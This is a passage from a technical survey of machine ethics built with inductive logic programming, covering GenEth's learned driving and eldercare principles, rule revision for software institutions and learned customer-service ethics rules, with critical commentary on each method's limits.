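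Case 1 involves only the first three duties. Its positive example is (0, 0, 2) and its negative one is (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with every bound at its minimum, (−2, −2, −2), so the principle covers both examples. It then raises the bounds until the negative example drops out. Raising the autonomy bound by one is enough:

```
autonomy >= -1
```

Case 2 adds the positive example (0, 2, −2) and the negative example (0, −2, 2). A single disjunct no longer works. To cover both positive examples, each of its bounds must be no higher than the smaller of their two values, so the bounds can be at most (0, 0, −2). But (0, 0, −2) is the negative example from Case 1, so any disjunct that covers both positive examples covers that one too. GenEth therefore gives each positive example its own disjunct:

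```
   lane >= -1 and autonomy >= -1
or lane >= 1
```

The first line covers Case 1 and the second covers Case 2. Together, they mean the car should leave the driver in control unless taking over would improve lane-keeping.

GenEth uses the covering search described earlier, but raises bounds instead of adding conditions. It avoids the problem that negation causes for covering because a principle contains no `not`, so adding a disjunct cannot undo the coverage of a case. GenEth restarts from the most general principle whenever the ethicist enters a new case.

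Case 3 introduces two new duties but doesn't change the principle, because the first disjunct already covers it. In Case 4, the first disjunct wrongly covers the negative example, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), so GenEth excludes it with a bound of −3 on harm prevention. No existing disjunct covers the positive example, so GenEth adds a third, `collision >= 1`.

After all six cases, the principle is:

```
   lane >= 1
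or collision >= 1
or harm_prevention >= 1
or speed_limit >= 1 and harm_prevention >= -1
or lane >= -1 and autonomy >= -1 and speed_limit >= -1
   and harm_prevention >= -1
```

Most parts of the principle can be traced to particular verdicts. For instance, the fourth disjunct lets the car take over from the speeding driver in Case 5. Its condition on harm prevention keeps it from applying to the drive to hospital in Case 3, where taking over would have a differential of −2. The last disjunct leaves the driver in control when little is at stake, as in Case 1.

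The disjunct about collisions is not needed to fit the data, because Case 4 has a harm-prevention differential of 4 and so the third disjunct covers it as well. Anderson and Anderson call the principle a concise statement of several important considerations and expect more cases to refine it. The principle also gives odd results on some untested cases. For example, when one action is better for lane-keeping and the other is better for avoiding a collision, it ranks each above the other.

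### When two verdicts contradict each other

Sometimes no principle can fit the cases as the ethicist has described them. Suppose the only degrees allowed are −1, 0 and 1, and an ethicist enters two cases of speeding. The ethicist would leave the first driver alone, who is slightly over the limit, but would have the car take control from the second, who is far over it. Both cases get the same scores, so taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) in each. The same tuple is therefore a negative example in the first case and a positive one in the second.

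GenEth detects the clash. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the cases must differ in some way that the numbers don't reflect, which could be a matter of degree. Widening the range for the speed limit to run from −2 to 2 gives the faster driver the tuple (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), as in Case 5. A bound of 3 on the speed limit then separates the two drivers.

The two cases could also differ in kind. If the slower driver were taking someone to hospital, the ethicist could add prevention of harm as a new feature, and the two tuples would differ in their last number. The ethicist adds to the vocabulary only when disagreements between cases require it. This partly answers a general worry about ILP, that whoever chooses the predicates decides in advance which norms the program can find.

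GenEth can miss a relevant feature, however, because it prompts for a new one only when two cases have the same description and opposite verdicts. If the missing feature coincides with one already in use, no contradiction arises and GenEth finds a principle without it. For example, if an ethicist never enters a case of someone speeding to a hospital, GenEth won't prompt for a feature that describes why people speed.

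The same mechanism can be useful when two ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson argue that the program shows whether the ethicists recognise different features, see different degrees of the same features, or weigh those features differently.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a principle for each domain. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's.

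One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%.

About 60% of the test questions (17) were training cases. GenEth's principles reproduce every training verdict by construction, so on those questions the test could only measure whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts. Such agreement matters because the whole approach depends on consensus, but it is not evidence about new cases.

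Only the 11 questions not used in training test how well the principles generalise. They received 55 answers, and the overall totals imply that between 38 and 55 of these (69% to 100%) were agreements. Without the project's ethicist, the range is 27 to 44 out of 44. Even a perfect score would have been limited evidence, because some of these questions closely resembled training cases. Of the two about driving, one was Case 4 without the car behind and the other was a milder version of Case 5.

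On every question, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program, and on 17 questions all five did. Agreement was weakest on treatment reconsideration, the kind of dilemma that MedEthEx addressed. Anderson and Anderson think people are less likely to use autonomous systems in this domain, and they take the stronger agreement in the other three domains as a good sign.

They also expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It might, but the new wording would draw the ethicists' attention to the features the project had already chosen. A harder test would give the ethicists ordinary descriptions of unfamiliar situations and let them decide what mattered.

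### Why the Andersons chose ILP

Anderson and colleagues reject the simpler approach of multiplying each duty's differential by a fixed weight and adding up the results, because fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. Two of the four MedEthEx cases show this. Let n, b and a be nonnegative weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the religious patient's refusal requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b). Trying again with the cancer patient requires n + b to be greater than a, so 4(n + b) must be greater than 4a. Together, the two cases require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible.

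Pontier and Hoorn (2012) ran into this problem in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. Their weighted-sum model for the same kind of dilemma used weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. To get the right verdict on the religious patient, they had to add a bonus of 2 for any action that fully respects autonomy. Without it, the model would have recommended trying again.

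Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the five duties, in the order of the table, fit all six driving cases. The argument against weights therefore depends on the medical cases, especially the verdict that a fully autonomous refusal is final no matter how much harm follows.

Anderson and Anderson also compare ILP with two other machine learning methods. Support vector machines, which separate examples with a mathematical boundary, can handle relationships that weights cannot, but the resulting model offers almost no explanation of its verdicts. Some programs that extract rules from such models require setting training cases aside, which is a serious problem when there are so few. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, produce readable rules. But for the driving cases, the Andersons found that a tree covered fewer cases outside the training set than GenEth's principle and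 was harder to understand. They give no figures for this, and covering more cases is an advantage only if the extra verdicts are right.

Their strongest argument is that the program can explain its choices. When a principle favours an action, the program can identify the disjunct responsible and the training cases that led to it. If the car takes over from a weaving driver, the program can cite the first disjunct and Case 2. An engineer who disagrees then knows which verdict to discuss with the ethicists.

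GenEth uses only a small part of what ILP offers. Its rules compare numbers in a fixed format and contain no relations between people or objects, such as who made a promise to whom. Anderson and Anderson accept this and argue that ethical preference doesn't need more, because the list of features can grow as new cases come in.

### Objections to consensus and to the numbers

Hooker and Kim object that the method rests on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and research suggesting that ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. They concede that the research on ethicists examined whether they act on their beliefs, not how good their intuitions are. The Andersons reply that expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". They also expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should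 treat people than on how people should treat one another.

When ethicists disagree, the Andersons hold that machines should not make the decision. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine cannot always abstain, because doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons' position works well for an adviser such as MedEthEx, which can hand a difficult case back to the health worker, but less well for the car, since leaving the driver in control is one of the two options in dispute.

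Another objection concerns the numerical scores. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that has an innocent manager sent to prison to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the gain, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason for the value of autonomy to depend on how many people benefit.

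This is a good argument against adding up scores, but each disjunct of a learned principle instead compares each duty with its own bound. In the MedEthEx rule, no amount of benefit can justify pressing a patient whose decision is fully autonomous. A principle could protect the manager in the same way if the ethicists' verdicts led the program to such a bound.

The objection has more force against the scoring itself. Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people it affects into one integer, so much of the ethical weighing happens before any learning begins. In driving Case 4, where a lone driver faces a hay bale, the car taking over scores −1 on collision prevention and not taking over scores −2. If the ethicist had given both actions −2, no case would have had a positive collision differential, and GenEth would have had no example to learn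 a disjunct about preventing collisions from. On harm prevention, the actions in Case 4 score 2 and −2, while those in Case 6, where there is a person in the road, score only 1 and −1. Someone reading the finished principle would see neither of these scoring choices.

The principle also doesn't represent time or probability. Anderson and Anderson call these meta-features because they affect the values of ethically relevant features without being such features themselves. They think a separate part of the system should work out how much harm an action would do at a given moment and how likely that harm is. This keeps the principles short, but someone must still decide whether a small risk of death should get the same value as a certain bruise. Anderson and Anderson add that a principle might one day attach probabilities to its disjuncts, to reflect how many ethicists agreed on the underlying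 cases.

### Robots that sort their actions

The Andersons first showed how duty scores could change over time in a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. The prototype, which they described in Scientific American in 2010, reminded patients to take their medicine. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that an overseer entered when the medicine was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer entered the same details for the expected benefit. The robot then adjusted the duty scores of its possible actions as the hours passed.

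Each time it had to decide what to do, the robot used the principle to sort these actions and chose one from the top of the list. The 2015 paper gives an imagined example set in a care home. A resident in the middle of a conversation puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable. Little is at stake, so respect for his autonomy takes priority and the robot accepts the delay. Later, he ignores a second reminder. By then, a doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. Preventing harm now takes priority, so the robot informs a nurse.

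Sorting requires a consistent ranking, which GenEth does not guarantee. If a principle ranks each of two actions above the other, as the driving principle sometimes does, the robot's choice may depend on the order in which it compares them.

A later version of the robot had a wider range of actions. A diagram in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the robot's perceptions feeding a matrix of possible actions, from which the principle selects the ethically preferable one. Besides reminding a patient to take medicine, the robot could charge its battery, look for tasks, talk to the patient, warn a patient who refused medicine or notify an overseer. It now had seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready for use and avoiding long periods without moving. The robot could repeat the decision about ten times a second.

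The Andersons developed their approach most fully in two 2018 journal articles. One is an extended account of *GenEth*, and the other, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, covers both a simulated and a physical robot.

Others have since tackled the same problems with different methods. At the Technical University of Munich, Meier, Hein and colleagues built *METHAD*, an algorithm that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, whereas MedEthEx dealt with only one. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, from Bioethics Today, studies robots for people with mild cognitive impairment and argues that a robot needs ethical guidance even for scheduling medication reminders and carrying out safety checks.

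## How are an institution's rules repaired when they give the wrong result?

GenEth starts again from the most general principle whenever an ethicist adds a case, but the designer of an institution usually has rules already and wants to keep most of them. In theory revision, a program changes existing rules as little as possible to fit the examples. Corapi and colleagues developed a form of theory revision for the institutions they build for software agents, because people find it hard to spot errors in such rules and harder still to choose the best correction.

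### An institution for sharing files

The repair method builds on an older model. Owen Cliffe's thesis, *Specifying and analysing institutions in multi agent systems* (2007), used answer set programming to check whether an institution's rules have particular good or bad properties.

The model consists of events and fluents. An outside event, such as scanning a book in the library, may count as an institutional event, such as a loan. A fluent is a property that can start and stop being true. Some fluents are plain facts, such as who has which book, and the rest are powers, permissions and obligations. An obligation specifies an event that must happen, a second event that serves as the deadline, and the violation that follows if the deadline comes first.

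The designer writes two kinds of rules. Generation rules determine which events count as which institutional events, and consequence rules start or end fluents. A fixed part of the program keeps each fluent true until a rule ends it, and adds any violations.

Corapi and colleagues test their method on an institution for sharing files. Each file consists of blocks, and at first every block has a single owner. After downloading a block, an agent must share one of its own before it downloads another. VIP agents are exempt. Any other agent that downloads without sharing commits a violation and also counts as a misuser, which costs it the power to download. The designer's first attempt has six rules, slightly shortened here:

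```
1: initiated(hasblock(X,B), T) :- occurred(myDownload(X,B), T).
2: initiated(perm(myDownload(X,B)), T) :- occurred(myShare(X), T).
3: terminated(pow(myDownload(X,B)), T) :- occurred(misuse(X), T).
4: terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)), T) :-
       occurred(myDownload(X,B), T).
5: occurred(myDownload(X,B), T) :-
       occurred(download(Y,Y,B), T), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B), T).
6: occurred(myShare(X), T) :-
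       occurred(download(Y,X,B), T), holdsat(hasblock(X,B), T).
```

The outside event `download(alice, bob, x3)` means that Alice takes block x3 from Bob, and `T` is the time. Rules 5 and 6 are generation rules. Under rule 6, for example, an agent has shared when somebody takes a block from it. The other four are consequence rules. An agent that downloads a block then has it (rule 1) but loses permission to download more (rule 4). Sharing restores the permission (rule 2), and misuse ends the power (rule 3).

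The rules have three mistakes. Rule 5 should contain `download(X,Y,B)`. As written, it applies only when an agent downloads from itself, so no real download counts. Rule 4 takes the permission away from VIPs as well as everyone else. Rule 3 can never apply, because no rule determines when misuse occurs.

### Testing the rules against a use case

The designer does not need to find these mistakes by reading. Instead, they write a use case, which pairs a trace (a time-ordered record of events) with the outcome it should have. This is the first one that Corapi and colleagues give:

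| Time | Event | Should it be a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice takes x3 from Bob | no |
| 2 | Charlie takes x3 from Bob | no |
| 3 | Bob takes x1 from Alice | no |
| 4 | Charlie takes x1 from Alice | no |
| 5 | Alice takes x5 from Charlie | no |
| 6 | Alice takes x4 from Bob | yes |

Charlie is a VIP, so he may download twice without sharing. Alice's download at time 5 is allowed because Bob and Charlie have taken x1 from her since her first download. She has shared nothing more by time 6.

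The designer adds the trace to the program, along with a constraint that discards any answer set without the expected outcome. If an answer set remains, the rules pass. When the trace is complete, the time this check takes grows in proportion to the trace's length. Here no answer set remains, because the error in rule 5 means that Alice's last download does not count as a download and so cannot be a violation.

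The designer now decides which rules the learner may change. By default, the learner may change the generation and consequence rules, but not the parts that carry fluents forward and produce violations. The learner returns one or more proposals, the designer chooses among them, and the cycle begins again. If the designer keeps the earlier use cases, they work like regression tests, which check that a fix hasn't broken something that used to work. All this happens before any agent uses the institution.

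### How the learner edits a rule

ASPAL, the learner, can add facts and rules to a program but cannot edit the ones already there. Corapi and colleagues get round this by rewriting the program so that each possible edit corresponds to something ASPAL can add. Athakravi (2011), in *Learning and discovering norms in the context of multi-agent systems*, shows what happens to rule 5:

```
occurred(myDownload(X,B), T) :-
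    try(5, 1, occurred(download(Y,Y,B), T)),
    try(5, 2, holdsat(hasblock(Y,B), T)),
    not exception(5, occurred(myDownload(X,B), T), Y).

try(5, 1, occurred(download(Y,Y,B), T)) :-
    not del(5,1), occurred(download(Y,Y,B), T).
try(5, 1, occurred(download(Y,Y,B), T)) :- del(5,1).
```

Each condition is now inside a `try` atom with two numbers that identify the rule and the condition's place in it. A second pair of `try` rules, omitted here, does the same for the condition about `hasblock`. At the start there are no `del` or `exception` atoms, so the rewritten rule behaves exactly like the original.

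To remove the first condition, the learner adds the fact `del(5,1)`. The last rule above then makes the `try` atom true whether or not anyone downloads anything, which has the same effect as deleting the condition.

To add a condition, the learner writes an exception. This one exempts VIPs from rule 4:

```
exception(4, terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)), T), B) :- isVIP(X).
```

Rule 4 applies only when there is no exception, so the exemption amounts to adding `not isVIP(X)` to its body. To add a condition without `not`, the learner makes the absence of that condition the exception. For instance, it can repair rule 5 by adding `del(5,1)` and an exception for every case in which `download(X,Y,B)` did not occur. This requires the `Y` at the end of the `exception` atom, because the exception has to refer to the agent that supplies the block, and that agent does not appear in the head of rule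 5.

A final step turns the learner's additions back into ordinary rules. It deletes the conditions marked `del` and moves each exception into the rule it belongs to. An exception with no conditions blocks the rule in every case, so the program deletes the rule. An exception with two conditions produces two copies of the rule, each with the negation of one condition. For example, if an agent is exempt only when it is both new and a VIP, one copy covers agents that are not new and the other covers agents that are not VIPs. When the two conditions share a variable, splitting them could lose the connection between them, so the program keeps the exception as a separate concept.

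### The smallest repair and the right one

Many revisions can fit the same use case, and the learner prefers those closest to the original rules. Corapi and colleagues allow four kinds of edit:

- deleting a rule
- adding a fact
- adding a condition to a rule
- deleting a condition from a rule

The revision distance between two sets of rules is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. A minimal revision stays within the templates and gives the expected outcomes in every answer set, and does so with the fewest edits. For example, adding `not reference(B)` to the library's first lending rule is a revision at distance 1. The designer can give some edits more weight than others.

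For the file-sharing use case, the learner first proposed these changes:

```
4: terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)), T) :-
       not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B), T).
5: occurred(myDownload(X,B), T) :- holdsat(hasblock(Y,B), T).
```

Rule 4 is now correct, but the new rule 5 is wrong. Under it, once anyone has a block, every agent counts as downloading that block at every moment. The proposal still passes because the use case covers only six downloads. At time 2, for example, the designer had specified only that Charlie's download of x3 was not a violation. Under rule 5, Alice also counts as downloading x3 and x4 at that time, just after losing her permission, and each of these nonexistent downloads is a violation.

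The way the learner counts edits helps to explain this result. The designer got a single letter wrong, but renaming a variable is not one of the four edits, so the learner has to delete the faulty condition and add a correct one. With the VIP exemption, that makes three edits, whereas the absurd proposal needs only two. Because the learner minimises edits, it chooses the wrong repair until a use case rules it out.

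The designer can discover the problem by asking the solver for every violation in the answer set that goes with the proposal. Corapi and colleagues then replaced the list of expected outcomes with a stricter one. Alice's download at time 6 must be a violation, and there must be no violations at any other time. Alice must also commit misuse at time 6, and nobody may commit it at any other time. The learner kept the new rule 4 and returned two further changes:

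```
5: occurred(myDownload(X,B), T) :-
       occurred(download(X,Y,B), T), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B), T).
7: occurred(misuse(X), T) :- occurred(viol(myDownload(X,B)), T).
```

These are the intended rules. Computing them took 23 seconds on a 2.8 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory. Rule 7 appeared only because the designer had added misuse to the expected outcome. The first use case did not mention misuse, so the missing rule did not count as a fault.

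### How much the convergence result promises

The theorem guarantees that Corapi and colleagues' method converges on the intended rules if the templates are adequate and the set of use cases is complete. A complete set is impractical even for the file-sharing institution. Three agents and the four blocks in the trace allow 24 different downloads, so there are about 191 million traces of six downloads each, and the designer would have to give the right outcome for every one. Even then, the use cases would determine only how the institution behaves, because two sets of rules that give the same results in every case fit equally well. The designer also can't use the theorem to decide when to stop, since rules that pass every use case so far may fail the next.

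The stricter use case still leaves some behaviour untested. The trace ends at the moment of Alice's misuse, so it doesn't test whether she actually loses her power to download, and it doesn't require Bob and Charlie to be innocent at time 6. A rule that made every agent a misuser as soon as one of them committed a violation would therefore pass. In Athakravi's version of the task, the templates exclude this rule because they require the same agent in the head and in the condition about violations. The VIP exemption also depends on her templates, which contain only one condition about an agent's status, `isVIP`. If they had also included one for new members, and Charlie had been the only new member, the learner could have exempted new members instead.

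Athakravi's results show that the danger is real. She reran the case study with a use case that allowed no violations except at time 6 but did not mention misuse. Two revisions fitted. One contained the intended versions of rules 4 and 5. The other included this rule:

```
occurred(misuse(X), T) :- isVIP(X).
```

This revision makes every VIP a misuser at all times. A misuser has no power to download, so Charlie's downloads no longer count as downloads and cannot be violations. The revision therefore satisfies the use case by removing the privilege that the use case was meant to protect. Athakravi's main contribution was a way to find questions that distinguish between competing revisions, such as whether Charlie's download at time 4 should count. She also gave the learner a more compact encoding, which took 6.26 seconds on average on a problem where the earlier encoding could run out of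 memory.

Both proposals are short enough for a designer to read, and anyone who reads the second will probably see that it is wrong. The method therefore depends on the designer to choose between them. That choice would be much harder with hundreds of rules, or when a bad revision has only remote effects.

### Repairing a rulebook that conflicts with a higher law

In the file-sharing case, a person had to write down the expected outcomes. When one set of rules has to comply with another, the expected outcomes can come from the higher-ranking set. *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) applies theory revision to this situation. Its case study is a university that must change its studentship programme after the government introduces new immigration rules.

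Li (2014) describes the background and the full method in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*. In March 2011 the British Home Secretary announced changes that reduced the hours foreign students could work. But a university studentship could require its holder to teach for a minimum number of hours, so a foreign student might have to break the terms of either the visa or the studentship.

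Li models each set of rules as a separate institution and runs the same trace through both. A weak conflict occurs when a fluent that both institutions recognise, such as a permission, holds in one and not in the other. The student can still avoid a violation by not taking the disputed action. In a strong conflict, one institution obliges the student to do something that the other does not permit, so a violation is unavoidable. The solver can check a given trace or search all traces up to a chosen length. If it finds no conflict, the institutions are compatible for traces of that length, though longer traces could still produce one.

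Each conflict becomes a negative example, which the revised rules must avoid. The program keeps the higher-ranking institution fixed and looks for the smallest change to the lower-ranking one. It again marks conditions with `try` and `del`, and it lists the possible additions separately, each with a weight of 1 unless the user changes it.

With three or more institutions, the order of repairs matters. Suppose a university's rules conflict with national law, and a department's rules conflict with the university's. The program should not change the department's rules to match university rules that are about to change. It therefore picks the largest set of conflicts in which no institution's rules are both changed in one repair and used as the standard for another. It resolves these conflicts, then searches for conflicts again.

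A revision can create a new conflict, so Li's argument that the process must end does not hold. Li reasons that each revision makes the institutions agree on the disputed fluent and so creates no new conflicts. One of Li's own examples can show the problem. A castle, a lord and a realm all require young men who register to serve in the army. The lord and the realm then exempt any only son, such as Tom, but the castle does not. Suppose the castle ranks lowest, and the learner resolves the conflict by adding "not an only son" to the castle's rule that creates the duty. Tom is now free of the castle's duty from the day he registers, but the lord and the realm still require him to serve until they announce the exemption, so the conflict now occurs earlier. The program may find this conflict in the next round, but Li's argument does not guarantee that the number of conflicts falls every time.

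Two repairs may both agree with the higher law but differ in what people care about most. For example, the university might have one rule that awards studentships and another that requires every holder to teach. Adding "not on a student visa" to either rule would remove the conflict with immigration law, but foreign students would keep their funding only if the condition were added to the teaching rule. Each repair is a single edit, so revision distance doesn't distinguish them either. The university has to choose between them or write use cases about who should receive a studentship.

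The later work on this method most relevant to legal rules came from people close to the original project. Two of Corapi's co-authors, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget, supervised Li's thesis, and another, Alessandra Russo, supervised Athakravi's. The researchers tested the technique on small models they had built themselves, so the results show that it works on known faults but not how often it would find the right repair in a large rulebook.

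Li's version also needs a strict ranking of all the institutions involved. Immigration law clearly outranks a university's studentship rules. But Li also modelled the position of Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which had to comply with European privacy law while American surveillance law required the company to hand over data. No common legislature or court ranks those two bodies of law, so the modeller has to choose which one ranks higher.

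## How can a general code of conduct be made specific from annotated cases?

A company's code of conduct is usually too vague to run as a program, unlike the rules a file-sharing institution starts with, which are precise enough even if some are wrong. The code may forbid staff to mislead or pressure customers without specifying which remarks do so. Claiming that a kettle never breaks, when it often does, is plainly misleading. Calling the kettle environmentally friendly is harder to judge if the claim is true but irrelevant to the customer's question.

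A general term such as "mislead" has open texture. Its meaning settles clear cases but leaves borderline ones for someone to decide as they come up. Redrafting helps only partly, because the new wording has borderline cases of its own.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a customer-service code that promises correspondence that is "easy to understand, professional and accurate". They argue that experts cannot write detailed rules in advance for every situation such a phrase covers. They propose writing the clear rules by hand, such as one that makes it unethical to give incorrect information, and learning the missing ones from conversations that people have labelled.

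### When is a green slogan unethical?

In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly. They consider this a breach of honesty, because the employee is using an emotive but irrelevant slogan to make a sale. The learner receives five answers, four of which have only placeholder names:

| Answer | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Label |
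|---|---|---|---|
| `environmentallyFriendly` | yes | no | unethical |
| `xxx` | yes | no | unethical |
| `yyy` | yes | no | unethical |
| `zzz` | no | yes | not unethical |
| `eee` | no | yes | not unethical |

The facts about the first answer, the mode declarations and the learned rule are as follows, with the notation slightly tidied:

```
answer(environmentallyFriendly).
sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly).
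not_relevant(environmentallyFriendly).

modeh unethical(+answer).
modeb sensitiveSlogan(+answer).
modeb not_sensitiveSlogan(+answer).
modeb relevant(+answer).
modeb not_relevant(+answer).

unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The rule is sensible, but the five cases don't establish it. Every sensitive slogan in the table is also irrelevant, so either condition alone would fit all the labels. XHAIL, the learner used here, is biased towards hypotheses with fewer conditions, so it should have dropped one of the two. If it had kept only `sensitiveSlogan`, an employee could not call a product environmentally friendly even when a customer asked about its effect on the environment. A sensitive but relevant slogan labelled acceptable would rule out that version, and a harmless irrelevant remark labelled acceptable would rule out the version that kept only irrelevance.

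In this example, the learned rule replaces the open-textured term "honest" with "sensitive" and "relevant", which also have borderline cases. Whoever supplies the facts has to decide whether a slogan is relevant, and that decision is a fixed input to the learner.

Dyoub and colleagues added two more situations. In one, an employee gives a client's information to another client without checking that the second client is authorised to have it. In the other, an employee says that a competitor uses substandard materials. They label the remark unethical even if it is true, because they consider speaking badly of competitors unprofessional. XHAIL learned one rule for each of the three situations. The rule about competitors has no exception for a customer who needs a safety warning, and the labels gave no basis for one. When a company's own staff label the cases, the system can learn the company's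 commercial etiquette as an ethical rule.

### Monitoring a chat

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that applies such rules to a customer-service chat. One component extracts the text of each answer and another translates it into logical facts, so "ProductX is environmentally friendly" becomes `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. The background knowledge lists this as a sensitive slogan. An answer set solver then applies the rules, and the program alerts the chatting agent, either a person or a chatbot, to any violation.

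The prototype uses negation as failure for relevance, so a slogan counts as irrelevant unless a fact shows otherwise. This default disadvantages the employee, who may get a warning just because nobody recorded what the customer wanted to know.

When the solver reaches no verdict, a human expert labels the case and the program learns a new rule from the label. The expert therefore does not review cases where an existing rule is too broad and gives the wrong verdict. The published rules can also only classify an answer as unethical, so without further rules for acceptable answers, every harmless reply would go to the expert.

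Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on what they call "a very small set of examples" and set up a website to collect more. The translator could handle only simple sentences, and people still had to write the mode declarations.

### Revising the rules one case at a time

XHAIL has to learn from the whole set of cases again whenever a new one arrives, much as GenEth does. Dyoub and colleagues therefore switched to ILED, an incremental learner based on XHAIL that revises its existing rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, show how this works on a series of sales claims. The first five cases are:

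| Case | Facts about the answer | Label | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | unethical | it is any answer at all |
| 2 | has supporting evidence | not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence |
| 3 | tells customers they will get fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | (no change) |
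| 4 | exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |
| 5 | does neither | not unethical | (no change) |

After Case 1, the shortest rule that fits is `unethical(V) :- answer(V)`. Case 2 contradicts it, so ILED adds a condition to that rule. It takes the condition from the support set, which stores the longest rules it has built from earlier cases. The one from Case 1 is:

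```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
```

The lack of evidence was a fact in Case 1, so the narrower rule still covers that case. Narrowing a rule also cannot make a previously acceptable answer unethical, but adding a new rule could, so the program needs the old cases as well as the support set. In this experiment, Dyoub and colleagues kept the cases in a database.

By Case 4, the support set contains long rules from both Case 1 and Case 3. The rules from the two cases share no useful condition, so ILED ends up with two rules, one narrowed using the long rules from Case 1 and the other using those from Case 3.

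The published example seems to contain an error at Case 3. It lists the rule as unchanged, but that rule doesn't cover the case, because the case includes no fact about whether the claim had evidence. Treating the missing fact as a lack of evidence would fix Case 3 but would make the answers in Cases 4 and 5 unethical, contrary to their labels. ILED should have added a rule at Case 3 and corrected it at Case 4.

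Dyoub and colleagues also wanted incremental learning so that the rules could keep up with changing ethical standards. Incremental learning can do this when a new verdict comes with a new fact, as in Case 2. But if a company reverses its verdict on an old case, the same facts get opposite labels, and no extra condition can separate the old version of the case from the new one.

### A care robot with a human teacher

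*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies the approach to a fictional care home, again using XHAIL. A resident, Carla, asks the robot, Hal, to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal has no rule for this and consults its human teacher, Robin, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. If he is, taking his insulin would harm him.

The training data contain six annotated cases. In three, a fact states that the person with the insulin is not diabetic, and taking it is acceptable. In the other three there is no such fact, and taking it is unethical. These are the mode declarations and the result:

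```
modeh unethical($actionName, +person, +time).
modeb notdiabetic(+person, +time).
modeb not notdiabetic(+person, +time).

unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) :-
    person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1, V2).
```

The dollar sign marks a constant, here the name of the action. The double negative makes the rule cautious, since Hal may take insulin only from someone it has positive grounds to believe is not diabetic. But diabetes is the only property in the templates, so the learner could not have found a rule about whether Dave agrees or how urgently Carla needs the insulin. Under the learned rule, Hal may take insulin without asking from anyone who isn't diabetic.

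A second rule makes it unethical to help a resident with COVID-19 leave their room. In the story, Hal later refuses to take a resident, Sara, to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. The rule alone doesn't support this refusal, because it requires a positive result at the time of the outing. In the training data, one resident is positive at time 2 and may go out at time 3. Hal would need another rule to determine how long a positive result counts.

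Dyoub and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and say the shortage of training examples is one of its challenges. Like their chatbot papers, it illustrates the method with worked examples and gives no accuracy figures.

### The 2024 comparison of incremental learners

*Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024, Computers, Materials & Continua) reports figures for ICILP/R*, a system designed to handle contradictory labels, which cause ILED to fail. The system scores each competing rule by subtracting the number of labels that conflict with it from the number that support it, then keeps the rule with the higher score.

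Their only ethical test uses a single message to a mental-health chatbot for teenagers: "I am so sad, I want to die." Some of the labels tell the chatbot to restrain the user and others to encourage them. The system kept this rule:

```
decision(restraint, X1) :- want_to_die(X1), input(X1).
```

Wang and colleagues count this as a success because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. But the learning did not use that law. If most of the labels had favoured encouragement, the same scoring would have kept the opposite rule.

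The remaining tests do not involve ethics. One uses 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, a collection of annotated video in which people meet, move or fight. Wang and colleagues replaced a small share of the labels with wrong ones, trained on 90% of the examples and tested on the rest. They measured the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

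| Share of wrong labels | F1 in training | F1 in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 0.896 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 0.836 | 0.664 |

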